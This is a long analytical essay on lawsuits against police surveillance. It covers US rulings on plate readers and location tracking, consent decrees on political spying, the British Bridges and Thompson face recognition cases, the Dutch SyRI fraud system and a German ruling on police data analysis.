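Like Williams, Dillon wants new rules as well as damages. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named as a defendant the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs the face recognition system that police use across the state. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer names the sheriff. A settlement like Detroit's could bind the two forces that investigated Dillon, but not the sheriff's office or the other Florida police who search its system.

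## Can one lawsuit stop a whole surveillance programme in the United States?

Robert Williams and the others whom police arrested after false face matches sued over mistakes. Other Americans sue over surveillance that works as intended, because they object to the police keeping a record of where everyone goes. A win in such a case could bind a whole city or, on appeal, several states. The plaintiffs usually have to persuade a judge that the record, or an officer's use of it, is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. If it isn't, the police need no warrant or particular reason.

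### When watching becomes a search

US law on electronic tracking starts from a ruling that favours the police, *United States v. Knotts* (1983). In the early 1980s, officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed the car carrying it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads reveals his route to anyone who looks. It added that "different constitutional principles" might apply if the police could one day watch any citizen around the clock.

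In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against police who had tracked a car by GPS for four weeks, because they had physically trespassed on the car to attach the device. In concurring opinions, five justices wrote that tracking someone for so long invades their privacy even without a trespass.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made that view the law. Investigators looking into a string of shop robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The records held 12,898 location points over 127 days. The Court held, by five votes to four, that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that obtaining seven days of such records is a search.

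This reasoning treats a collection of facts as private even if each fact is public. A neighbour may see someone enter a clinic, and a stranger may see the same person at a union meeting, but nobody expects one observer to see every trip for months. Police could once do that only by assigning a team to follow a suspect, which cost too much to do often. Phone records cost almost nothing to consult and cover everybody, including people the police did not suspect at the time.

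A judge who accepts this reasoning still has to decide how large the collection must be. *Carpenter* did not settle that, so lawyers in plate reader cases argue about the number of cameras and sightings.

### Planes over Baltimore

Baltimore's police hired a company in 2020 to fly planes with cameras over the city. The planes filmed about 90 percent of Baltimore for an estimated 12 hours a day, and the company generally kept the images for 45 days. Each person or car appeared only as a blurred dot, but analysts could follow a dot to or from a crime scene.

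Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a local activist group, sued with two residents before the flights began. A judge refused to stop the programme, and the planes flew for the full six-month pilot. In November 2020 a panel of the federal appeals court for the region, the Fourth Circuit, upheld his decision. In June 2021 the court's full bench reversed the panel by eight votes to seven. It held that looking through the images was a search that required a warrant, because police could use them to work out the whole of a person's movements, even though each person appeared only as a dot.

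By then the city had dropped the programme after what the court called "mixed results". The case continued only because the police still held some of the images. The lawsuit therefore did not stop any flights, and the city's own decision to drop the programme met the test for abandonment.

The ruling still matters because it binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Police in those states who wanted to fly the same planes would need warrants to use the footage. But the ruling also gave later judges an extreme case to compare other systems with, and camera networks look modest next to a plane that films a whole city.

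### Norfolk's cameras

The two Norfolk residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, relied on both *Carpenter* and the Baltimore ruling. In February 2025 Judge Mark Davis refused to dismiss their suit, finding it plausible that the city's cameras amounted to a dragnet. But in January 2026, after both sides had gathered evidence, he ruled for the city.

His opinion for the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia separates two stages. The cameras first photograph every passing car and store the pictures, which an officer may later search. The residents could challenge the photographing and storage because the cameras photograph them whenever they drive past. They could not challenge the searches, because the police had never looked them up outside the lawsuit and neither of them expected the police to.

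That split nearly decided the case. The city argued that pictures reveal no one's movements until someone looks at them, so collecting them can't be a search. Davis thought the city would "surely prevail" on that approach, but he left the question open and asked what the database could reveal if an officer queried it. If other judges adopt the city's argument, only people whom police have looked up will be able to win, and most of them will never find out that they were looked up.

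On the wider question, Davis compared Norfolk's cameras with the phone records in *Carpenter*. The cameras recorded each resident's full plate two or three times a day on average, and both residents were among the 5 percent of drivers recorded most often. Carpenter's phone produced 30 to 50 times as many location points. The cameras cover 75 places in a city with more than 1,700 miles of road, which Davis compared to laying a black sheet of paper with 75 holes over the Baltimore images. A phone also goes indoors with its owner, while a plate reader loses track of a car as soon as it leaves the junction.

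The residents replied that police don't need a complete record. Their experts showed that a few sightings, combined with traffic models, could help reconstruct a driver's likely route. Davis rejected this "jigsaw" theory. He reasoned that the more other police work it takes to fill the gaps, the less the tracking can be attributed to the cameras themselves. He accepted that a well-placed camera could link a car to one church or business, but so could an ordinary pole camera outside, which is lawful.

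From the residents' point of view, this is the weakest part of the opinion, because a single camera near a clinic may be enough to reveal something a person wants to keep private. But Davis was applying precedents about "the whole" of someone's movements, and the evidence about Norfolk fell well short of showing that.

He left open the possibility that the cameras could become unlawful. Asked when plate readers become too intrusive, his opinion answered "not today". In a footnote he imagined a city with a camera at one street corner, then the next, and the next, and said the result might resemble the GPS tracking in *Jones*. Other federal judges have added similar warnings while ruling for the police.

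Davis said nobody could specify how many sightings would be too many. Matching Carpenter's 101 points a day would take 30 to 50 times as many sightings, or roughly 5,300 to 8,800 cameras if sightings rose in proportion to cameras. The footnote suggests he would stop a city long before it had that many. But a city attorney who reads the opinion learns only that 176 cameras are allowed, and has no reason to advise against buying 20 more.

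A test like this makes it hard to know when to sue. The Norfolk residents sued when the network was, in the judge's view, still too small. If they wait until it is big enough, the police will have spent years building investigations around it.

Virginia's legislature changed the rules while the suit was pending. A state law in force since July 2025 cut the storage period from 30 days to 21 and barred police from sharing the data with agencies outside the state. It also requires audits and limits searches to certain purposes, such as investigating a reasonably suspected crime or finding a missing person. Davis treated the law as some evidence that the public accepts the cameras within those limits. There is no sign that the lawsuit led to the law. The number of cameras did not fall, and the state's Court of Appeals had counted 172 in an earlier criminal case.

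Schmidt and Arrington have appealed to the Fourth Circuit (No. 26-1227), and the case was still pending in October 2026. The result is hard to predict because the same court ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes by only one vote, and in 2025 it split seven to seven on whether police conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location history.

Even if the residents win, the cameras might stay on. They asked for an injunction, but the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that a federal judge's order should generally go no further than giving the plaintiffs complete relief. Norfolk could therefore offer to delete every sighting of the residents' two cars. The residents would answer that the system has to photograph a plate before it can recognise it, so the city can't exempt them without changing the system for everyone. A class action on behalf of all drivers would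 avoid much of this argument, if a judge allowed one.

### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

Five months after Davis ruled, the US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search.

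The Court disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and a sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed on other grounds. Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment has never been limited to an intrusion that "goes too far". A two-hour limit does little to protect someone if police can pick any two hours from a record of that person's entire life. This weakens the method Davis used in Norfolk, which was to count the sightings and find too few.

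But Kagan also explained why *Knotts* did not help the government. One reason was that the police in *Knotts* had followed a car only on public roads, while people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices. A city with plate readers can quote that passage as confidently as its opponents quote the other.

Gorsuch asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer tailing him for the same time would not. The majority answered that no officer could have tailed everybody in advance. A national licence plate database comes close to doing that, but only for cars and only where there are cameras.

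Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved users' location history from its own servers to their phones, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer such warrants. The move shut off the main source of this data almost a year before the justices ruled in a case about a 2019 robbery.

### Oklahoma and Alabama

The first big test of how *Chatrie* applies to plate readers was a drug case. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* that a Tulsa County deputy noticed Melisa Kyle's car in May 2026 because it had a California plate. He searched Flock's national database and found about 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month. He stopped her, asked about her travels, searched the car and found a large amount of methamphetamine.

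Flock's system prompts officers to enter a reason for a search. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma* (2026) reports that the deputy typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" before he had seen any violation. Smalley reports that he had already seen Kyle change lanes without signalling. Even if he had, a lane change doesn't call for searching a month of someone's travel history.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Sara Hill ruled that the deputy had carried out an unconstitutional search and excluded the drugs as evidence. She accepted that cameras reveal less than phones do, but pointed out that phones also move through public places in plain view and the Supreme Court still protects their records. She was troubled that police could passively log everyone's whereabouts for a long time and use the log "for any purpose whenever convenient".

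In late November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to exclude plate reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Lewis relied on the rule from *Knotts* and said the system offers a "snapshot" of a car at one moment. Hill had worried that the cameras might become like a fleet of drones over a city, and Lewis replied that he had to judge the system as it is.

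Davis and Hill reached different conclusions about similar numbers of sightings. Two or three sightings a day over Norfolk's 21-day storage period comes to between 40 and 60, about the same as the 50 the deputy found for Kyle. Davis thought that number too small to reveal a person's life, while Hill thought it too large for an officer to collect on a hunch. It probably helped Kyle that a deputy had looked her up and that her sightings covered several states.

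Tokson reads the recent federal and state cases as a turn against searching licence plate data without a warrant. Reason, which is also critical of the cameras, says such challenges have been "almost uniformly unsuccessful". Reason is right on the count of cases. Even the judge who called the question "close and difficult" in *United States v. Sturdivant*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, found that the cameras had left long gaps in the record of the defendant's movements. But most of those rulings came before *Chatrie*, so they are less useful for predicting what appeals courts will do.

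### What excluding evidence does to a police department

Kyle won a motion to suppress. The order covered the drugs because a judge can also exclude evidence that an unlawful search led police to, known as the "fruit of the poisonous tree". The Supreme Court justifies suppression mainly as a deterrent, on the theory that officers won't search unlawfully if they can't use what they find.

One advantage of suppression over damages is that the officer usually hears about it when the case collapses, whereas many police departments never study the lawsuits against them. In the 1980s Myron Orfield interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers, who told him that they learned when judges excluded their evidence and that the rule had led them to use warrants more. In a later study, Chicago judges and lawyers told him that officers often lied in court to keep their evidence from being excluded. A deputy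 could easily do the same by claiming that a stop was for a traffic violation.

Judges admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved invalid. The Supreme Court created this good-faith exception in *United States v. Leon* (1984) and has since extended it to officers who followed binding appeals court rulings that judges later overturned. The Court reasons that excluding the evidence would deter nobody, since the officers thought they were obeying the law.

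This means that the first defendants to win the argument about a new technology often still lose the case. When the Fourth Circuit split over Chatrie, seven judges thought the police had searched his data. Most of those seven also thought the warrant was defective, but most of them would still have admitted the evidence. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting from the Supreme Court's ruling, thought the Fourth Circuit would probably do the same again. Kyle was in a better position because the deputy had no warrant to rely on, but prosecutors could argue on appeal that the deputy relied on years of rulings in favour of the police. Most of those rulings came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

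Suppose a police department runs 20,000 plate searches a year and one in 100 contributes to a criminal charge. If one in ten of those 200 defendants moves to suppress, and one in ten of the motions succeeds, the department loses two cases a year. The other searches still help it find stolen cars and missing people. These figures are made up, but a chief would not turn the cameras off with any plausible numbers.

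If an appeals court issued a binding ruling for the defence, all 20 motions might succeed, and most of the other 180 defendants would file their own. The department would probably respond by requiring a warrant for long searches of one car's history, which would make the system less useful without ending it. Alerts for stolen cars would probably continue because they don't involve anyone's past movements. If prosecutors appeal in Kyle's case and lose, the ruling would apply in Oklahoma, Kansas, Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming.

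A single suppression ruling can change little, as a case in Oklahoma shows. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024) reports that a state judge in McClain County excluded plate reader evidence in 2024 because he thought state law did not permit police to use the cameras that way. State representative Tom Gann expected the ruling to be the first of many (Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024)). Less than two years later, the Tulsa deputy was searching the same company's database.

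Suppression also doesn't help people whom the police look up but never charge. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who, it said, had given herself an abortion. The sheriff told the news site 404 Media that her family feared she would bleed to death.

### San Jose

In California, campaigners have tried to use the state constitution, which expressly protects privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose over its camera network on behalf of two local non-profits, one working with immigrants and the other with Muslims. EFF's *SIREN and CAIR-CA v. San Jose* (2025) reports that the network has nearly 500 cameras, which collect millions of records a month. The suit asked that police get a warrant before searching the records, not that the city take the cameras down.

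Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the San Jose case on 2 October 2026, the day after Hill's ruling in Oklahoma. Menconi (2026) reports in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* that he followed an earlier California appeals decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. Nishar and Crocker (2026) object in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that he ignored the Supreme Court's cases on aggregating location data. They work for EFF, which lost the case, but their objection has some force because *Carpenter* concerned what a long record of public trips reveals.

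The groups have appealed, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026), and the city also faces a separate federal suit. An appeals court can more easily depart from the earlier decision than El-Hajj could.

San Jose won at an earlier stage than Norfolk did. El-Hajj dismissed the claim before either side had gathered evidence, so no expert counted how often the cameras record a typical driver. The Norfolk residents also lost, but they put figures on the public record that a city council or a later judge can use.

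### Court orders that lasted for decades

Lawsuits have restrained American police surveillance for long periods, but they did so through settlements, in cases about spying on political groups. In 1971 the lawyer Barbara Handschu and other activists sued New York's police for infiltrating political groups and keeping files on them. A federal judge, Charles Haight, approved a settlement in 1985. Under this "Handschu decree", police could investigate political activity only if they had specific information linking it to a crime and approval from a three-member panel that included a civilian.

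After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the police told Haight that the rules were too strict, and in 2003 he relaxed them. He tightened the court's control again within months, after learning that officers had questioned arrested anti-war protesters about their politics. In 2011 the Associated Press revealed that the force had been mapping Muslim neighbourhoods and watching mosques. The activists' lawyers went back to Haight in the same case. He rejected their first deal with the city because he found it too weak, and in 2017 he approved a stronger one that put an outside lawyer on the committee that reviews these investigations.

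Chicago's decree fared worse. After suits over a police intelligence unit known as the Red Squad, the city agreed in the early 1980s to restrict investigations of people's political activity. In 2001 a federal appeals court ordered the decree loosened. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the Red Squad was long gone and that the city needed more freedom to deal with gangs and terrorists. A judge ended the decree in 2009.

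Posner's argument would work against almost any successful decree. If the police obey it, the abuses stop, and the city can say the order is no longer needed. The Supreme Court had made decrees easier to revise in 1992, when it held that a city can ask a judge to revise one after a significant change in circumstances.

In Memphis, the mayor had police intelligence files burned in 1976 while activists were trying to see them. The city signed a decree in 1978 that banned "political intelligence". The decree had no end date, but for almost 40 years it had little visible effect. In 2017, a list of people who needed a police escort in City Hall came to light, and it included local activists. The ACLU of Tennessee asked a federal court to enforce the decree.

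Judge Jon McCalla ruled in October 2018 that the city had broken the decree. Among other things, police had used a fake Facebook account under the name Bob Smith to befriend activists and read their posts. McCalla appointed a monitor and ordered the police to train officers on the decree and regularly give him lists of the terms they searched for on social media.

The 1978 Memphis decree still covered police spying on Facebook in 2018 because it banned spying on political activity, whatever the method, instead of naming the tools of the time. It also mattered in both New York and Memphis that somebody could return to court under the old order, because new plaintiffs would have had to show, as *Lyons* requires, that the police were likely to spy on them again.

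The New York decree has stayed more active than the Memphis one because the same lawyers monitored it for more than 40 years and the same judge kept the case. Nobody was checking compliance in Memphis, and the decree there was revived only after a list leaked. Detroit's face recognition settlement is closer to the New York model because the ACLU must be told about any change to the rules, but the court's power over the settlement ends in 2028.

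None of these decrees would help the Norfolk drivers much. Norfolk's cameras photograph every car, whatever the driver's politics, so a ban on political spying would at most restrict whom officers look up. New York's police set up a face recognition unit in 2011, while the Handschu decree was in force, and still use the technology.

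## What did the campaign against live face recognition in Britain achieve?

The Norfolk residents and the groups in San Jose are still waiting for a court to rule in their favour, but a British challenge to a whole surveillance programme succeeded in 2020, when judges found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. Police and ministers then rewrote the rules. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a second challenge, to the use of live face recognition by the Metropolitan Police in London (the Met).

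### Edward Bridges and the Cardiff cameras

South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near two of those deployments in Cardiff. On 21 December 2017 he passed within about ten feet of a police van on Queen Street, a busy shopping area. Its watchlists held 919 people, including more or less everyone the force suspected of a crime. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police arrested two people. On 27 March 2018 he was near an arms fair where police had pointed cameras at the entrance. The software correctly identified one person, who had made a bomb threat at the previous year's fair, and police made no arrests.

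Bridges couldn't prove that the cameras had recorded him, because the system immediately deletes any face that doesn't match the watchlist. The police did not dispute that he had been recorded, so the courts heard the case. An American federal court might have spent months on whether he had standing to sue.

Liberty, a British civil liberties group, backed his case, but he lost on every ground in September 2019. In August 2020 three appeal judges unanimously allowed his appeal on three of its five grounds.

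He won first on the ground that the police had too much discretion. Under Article 8, the rules for an intrusion into private life must be clear enough to limit what officers can do. The force's documents allowed it to put on a watchlist "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could mean anyone of interest to the police. To show where the cameras could go, the force could cite only a statement that it had tried them at "all event types".

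The second successful ground concerned the data protection impact assessment, which an organisation must write before it uses personal data in a risky way. The force had wrongly assumed in its assessment that the scanning complied with Article 8, and so had not dealt with the risks of giving officers so much discretion.

Bridges also won under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never checked whether the software was biased, and the manufacturer would not release details of the faces it had trained the software on. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and reported seeing no bias, but he had counted only the people the software flagged. To compare error rates, he also needed to know how many people of each race and sex had walked past, and the system had deleted that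 information. The judges added that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

He lost on proportionality, meaning whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The judges considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and held that a negligible effect does not gain weight because the cameras affect other people too. It was "not a question of simple multiplication". This may matter more for later cases than anything he won, because the usual objection to live scanning is that it intrudes slightly on a huge number of people. The judges did leave some room for a challenge to a general policy, where a court might weigh the effect on everyone. Bridges had complained only about his own treatment. (His other unsuccessful ground concerned a policy document that the law did not yet require when the cameras scanned him.)

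The judges granted a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully on these points, but did not ban the technology. Court of Appeal officials noted that the force would not appeal. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

### The rules that followed

South Wales Police paused live scanning, although the pandemic had already cancelled most of the events where it would have used the cameras. By May 2023 it was using them again, at a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff.

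The appeal judges had suggested that the government could amend its national code on surveillance cameras, and ministers did so in 2021. Under the amended code, police forces should publish the categories of people they put on watchlists and their criteria for choosing when and where to scan. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales, issued national guidance that let forces put victims and possible witnesses on watchlists as well as suspects. That is clearer than "other persons where intelligence is required", but not obviously narrower. The judges had asked for clear limits but declined to say how tight they should be.

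The equality ruling had a more concrete result. In 2023 the Met commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test its software on footage from real deployments. With a similarity threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in errors by race or sex. At lower thresholds it found more false matches for Black people. The Met has never set the threshold below 0.6, and raised it to 0.64 in July 2024. The police now know which settings to avoid, something South Wales Police had not tried to find out before Bridges sued.

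### Shaun Thompson's claim

Unlike Bridges, Shaun Thompson was misidentified. In February 2024, the Met's cameras confused him with his brother, whom police wanted for breaching bail after he allegedly injured Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still held Thompson, the alleged victim, for almost 30 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*.

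Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch's director. The Met asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed its policy, accepting that parts of it were unclear and might make it look more permissive than intended. The Met published a new policy on 11 September 2024. That December, Thompson settled the part of the claim about his own stop for an undisclosed sum.

The Met decided on 14 March to carry out the review that led to the new policy. Thompson and Carlo filed their claim about ten weeks later, so the filing did not prompt the review. Officers had stopped Thompson only three weeks before the decision, however, and that incident may have contributed. Because of the settlement, no judge ruled on the policy in force when he was stopped. Thompson and Carlo continued with a challenge to the new one.

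Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, decided a narrow question: whether the policy left so much discretion that its scope was "dependent on the will of those who apply it". Under the policy, the Met can scan crowds only in one of three "use cases":

- **Hotspots.** A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across that is in the worst quarter of its local police area for crime, or for how fast crime is rising. Police may also scan where they expect to find missing people.
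- **Security operations.** These protect critical national infrastructure, or public events where intelligence suggests a threat to safety. The Met has used this power at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival.
- **Specific intelligence.** Police can scan a place where they have information that a particular person they are looking for is likely to be.

Each use case has its own rules about who can be on the watchlist. A senior officer must decide that the deployment is proportionate, and an alert alone is not normally enough for an arrest.

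The judges found this very different from *Bridges*, where it was unclear who might be on a watchlist or how camera locations were chosen. Each Met deployment had to satisfy all the rules on its purpose, who could be on the watchlist and where the cameras could go, and a chain of command checked it. The judges also considered it significant that the claimants' barrister, who had represented Bridges too, could not name a specific missing safeguard.

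### What the judges would not consider

Thompson and Carlo's lawyers tried to show that the rules barely limit the police in practice. Martin Utley, a professor who usually applies mathematics to healthcare, first estimated that the police could scan in 85 percent of London. After the Met objected that he had included places such as back gardens and the Thames, he counted only roads and paths and got 62 percent. The Met's own figure was 7.6 percent.

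The judges refused to admit his reports. In their view, the legal test is whether the rules prevent arbitrary decisions, so the share of London a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful. They also excluded two of Carlo's statements, which consisted largely of opinion or described how police used the cameras in practice, and a statement that the Met had filed in reply.

This is a reasonable way to decide a question of law, but it means a court may learn very little from judicial review about how much scanning a policy allows. For example, a crime hotspot is a place in the worst quarter of its local police area, so about a quarter of every area will qualify however low crime falls. The claimants did not challenge the choice of a quarter, and the judges treated it as a matter for the police.

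They did not argue proportionality or the equality duty either. Their barrister mentioned the risk of race discrimination, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" it. A proportionality argument would have been difficult after *Bridges*, though the appeal judges in that case thought it might be right to weigh the effect on everyone in a challenge to a general policy, as this was. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) makes the related criticism that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

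The Met conceded that some people on a hotspot watchlist, such as those wanted by the courts, need not have any connection with the place. Holgate and Farbey replied that adding their names does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by. That reasoning looks weak, because a longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it. Test results quoted in the same judgment show false alerts rising from one in 60,000 faces with 1,000 names on the watchlist to one in 6,000 with 10,000 names. The Met's watchlists averaged 15,537 names in the eight months after the new policy, about 17 times as many as on Queen Street. False alerts are rare at the current threshold, so the extra harm is probably small, though not zero.

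Thompson planned to appeal, according to *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*. In *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026), Big Brother Watch was asking for donations towards an appeal by 30 April. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

### Did winning reduce the scanning?

British police forces publish their figures in different forms, so the table combines several counts. The totals for all forces come from the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit. The figures for the year to September 2025 come from the Met's annual report. The Croydon figures cover a pilot of cameras fixed to street furniture and come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

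| Force and period | Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, May 2017 to April 2019 | About 50 | About 500,000 | 208 of 290 alerts in one year | No total |
| Met, Oxford Circus, 27 February 2020 | 1 | 8,600 | 7 of 8 alerts | 1 |
| Met, 2020 to 2023 | 32 | No total | No total | No total |
| All forces, 2023 | At least 63 | Less than half the 2024 figure | No total | No total |
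| All forces, 2024 | At least 256 | Nearly 4.7 million | No total | No total |
| Met, year to September 2025 | 203 | Over 3.1 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met, Croydon, six-month pilot, 2025–26 | Fixed cameras | Over 470,000 | No total | 173 |

The first victory reduced scanning only briefly, if at all. The Met scanned no crowds in 2021, but the pandemic explains that at least as well as the ruling does. In the eight months after it adopted its new policy, it scanned crowds 130 times, about four times its total for 2020 to 2023.

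Accuracy improved a great deal. In South Wales, 72 percent of the alerts that the officer reviewed were false. At the Met, 2.1 percent of alerts were false between January and early September 2024, and none of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year were false. The litigation probably accounts for only a little of the improvement. Developers were improving the software anyway, and the Met raised its threshold about seven weeks before it adopted the new policy.

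### Safeguards or a licence to expand?

Campaigners can fairly claim to have improved the rules. People in London can now read who may be on a watchlist and where the cameras may go, and they can hold the police to those rules, since a deployment outside the three use cases would be open to challenge in court. Without the appeal in *Bridges*, South Wales Police would have kept a court ruling that its vague documents were good enough, and other forces could have copied them. Thompson also received money.

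The cases also made it easier for the police to defend expanding their use of the technology. The appeal judges identified gaps in the rules, the police filled them, and a second court approved the revised rules. On the day of the second judgment, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the question was no longer whether to use live face recognition but "why we would choose not to". He added that Parliament should enable the technology and not over-regulate it, according to *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*.

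It is harder to show that the litigation caused the growth. The Met began routine use in January 2020, seven months before Bridges won his appeal against the first ruling, so it evidently didn't need a stricter policy to start. If Bridges had never sued, the Met would probably have expanded its scanning anyway, under looser rules. The appeal ruling may have mattered more to smaller forces, which could adopt the national guidance without working out the law for themselves. Nobody has shown how many of the thirteen forces that have used the technology would have held back without the ruling.

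The litigation's effect on Parliament is less certain. The government began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, before the High Court heard Thompson and Carlo's case, so their defeat can't have prompted it. *Bridges* may have contributed by leaving the police with a patchwork of codes, guidance and local policies. The 2026 ruling makes a new law somewhat less urgent, because the Met's policy stands unless an appeal succeeds.

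In June 2026 the Met announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho, although Big Brother Watch wanted it to wait for Parliament. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December. Thompson and Carlo had asked the judges to consider where permanent cameras might lead, but the judges declined because doing so would involve speculation.

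In late November the Met also began a six-month trial of face recognition on 100 officers' phones, according to Privacy International (2026), another campaign group. The High Court approved the 2024 policy, but that policy covers cameras that scan passers-by, so it would take another case to settle whether the rules for the phones are good enough.

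## What happened after campaigners won in other countries?

Some courts outside Britain have ordered stronger remedies than the declaration Edward Bridges won. Dutch judges removed the legal basis of a fraud detection system, German judges struck down police powers to analyse data, and judges in Buenos Aires ordered that a live face recognition system stay off. Some governments still kept a similar tool under another law or name.

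### SyRI in the Netherlands

*Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI, or "system risk indication") was a Dutch government system that automatically flagged people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes, based on official records. It used no cameras. The fullest description is in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended it.

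Public bodies such as a city and the tax administration would ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project, then hand over their files. A processor replaced names with codes and compared the files using a risk model. The model gave points for each suspicious sign, with more for rarer ones, and anyone above a cut-off score became a potential hit. Analysts then reviewed the decoded hits and removed false ones. The minister sent a "risk report" on each remaining person to the bodies that had asked for the project.

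One official example of suspicious behaviour was renting several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data outside them. The government had launched five projects since 2015, all in what it considered problem districts.

A coalition of civil society groups and two writers sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The court declared the writers' claims inadmissible, so the case succeeded without an individual claimant.

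In February 2020 the judges held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention. They accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, but objected that nobody could check how the system worked. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but the judges could not confirm this or rule out that the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The law did not require the government to tell people about a risk report on them, which could stay on a register for two years.

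The court ruled that the section authorising SyRI, Section 65 of the relevant Act, had no binding effect for the claimant groups and the people they represented. But the court left Section 64 in force, which lets the same public bodies pool data to fight fraud. It also refused to order the government to publish its risk models or delete the data. The claimants received €3,250.51 in legal costs, and nobody received damages.

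Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that pressure from the case led Rotterdam and several other municipalities to stop using SyRI in 2019, before any judge had ruled. It also reports that the government did not appeal.

Similar profiling continued, though no longer under that name. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, journalists obtained documents showing that agencies were still profiling residents of dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. They looked for signs such as being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare, or having a partner abroad. Some projects used a risk model that had contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The minister responded by announcing an external review.

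The legal experts who called this a slightly adapted SyRI included members of the coalition that had sued, so they were not neutral. But the documents support their main point that agencies were still combining records to pick out suspicious households. The judgment may have made this easier by leaving the data-sharing power in place. It also never established what was in SyRI's risk model, so nobody could compare the old system with its successor in detail.

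Parliament has since given some data sharing a firmer legal basis. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the law took effect on 1 March 2025 and sets strict conditions for four existing partnerships, which deal mainly with organised crime, money laundering and complex local problems such as domestic violence. Dutch campaigners nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". The nickname is only partly fair, because the law is not a general licence to look for benefit fraud, although one partnership produces reports for tracing hidden assets, including money on which people have evaded tax.

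### Police data analysis in Germany

Police in the German state of Hesse use a platform called hessenDATA, built on software from the American company Palantir. It searches police databases that officers would otherwise consult one by one, and shows links between people, places and events. Hamburg had passed a law allowing a similar system but had not started using one.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German strategic litigation group, organised constitutional complaints against both laws. The journalists' union and three other associations also backed the Hamburg complaint, filed in November 2020, according to the GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

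The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both complaints on 16 February 2023. Its decision, *Automated data analysis* (2023), states that analysing stored data in this way interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police use. The claimants therefore did not have to prove that an officer had looked them up. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington would have needed that proof to challenge searches of Norfolk's plate records.

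The court accepted that the police may analyse data, but held that the more an analysis can reveal, the stronger their reason for it must be. The police may use the most intrusive kinds only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, from an identifiable danger. Both laws failed because they let the police analyse data as a precaution against future crimes, without such a danger.

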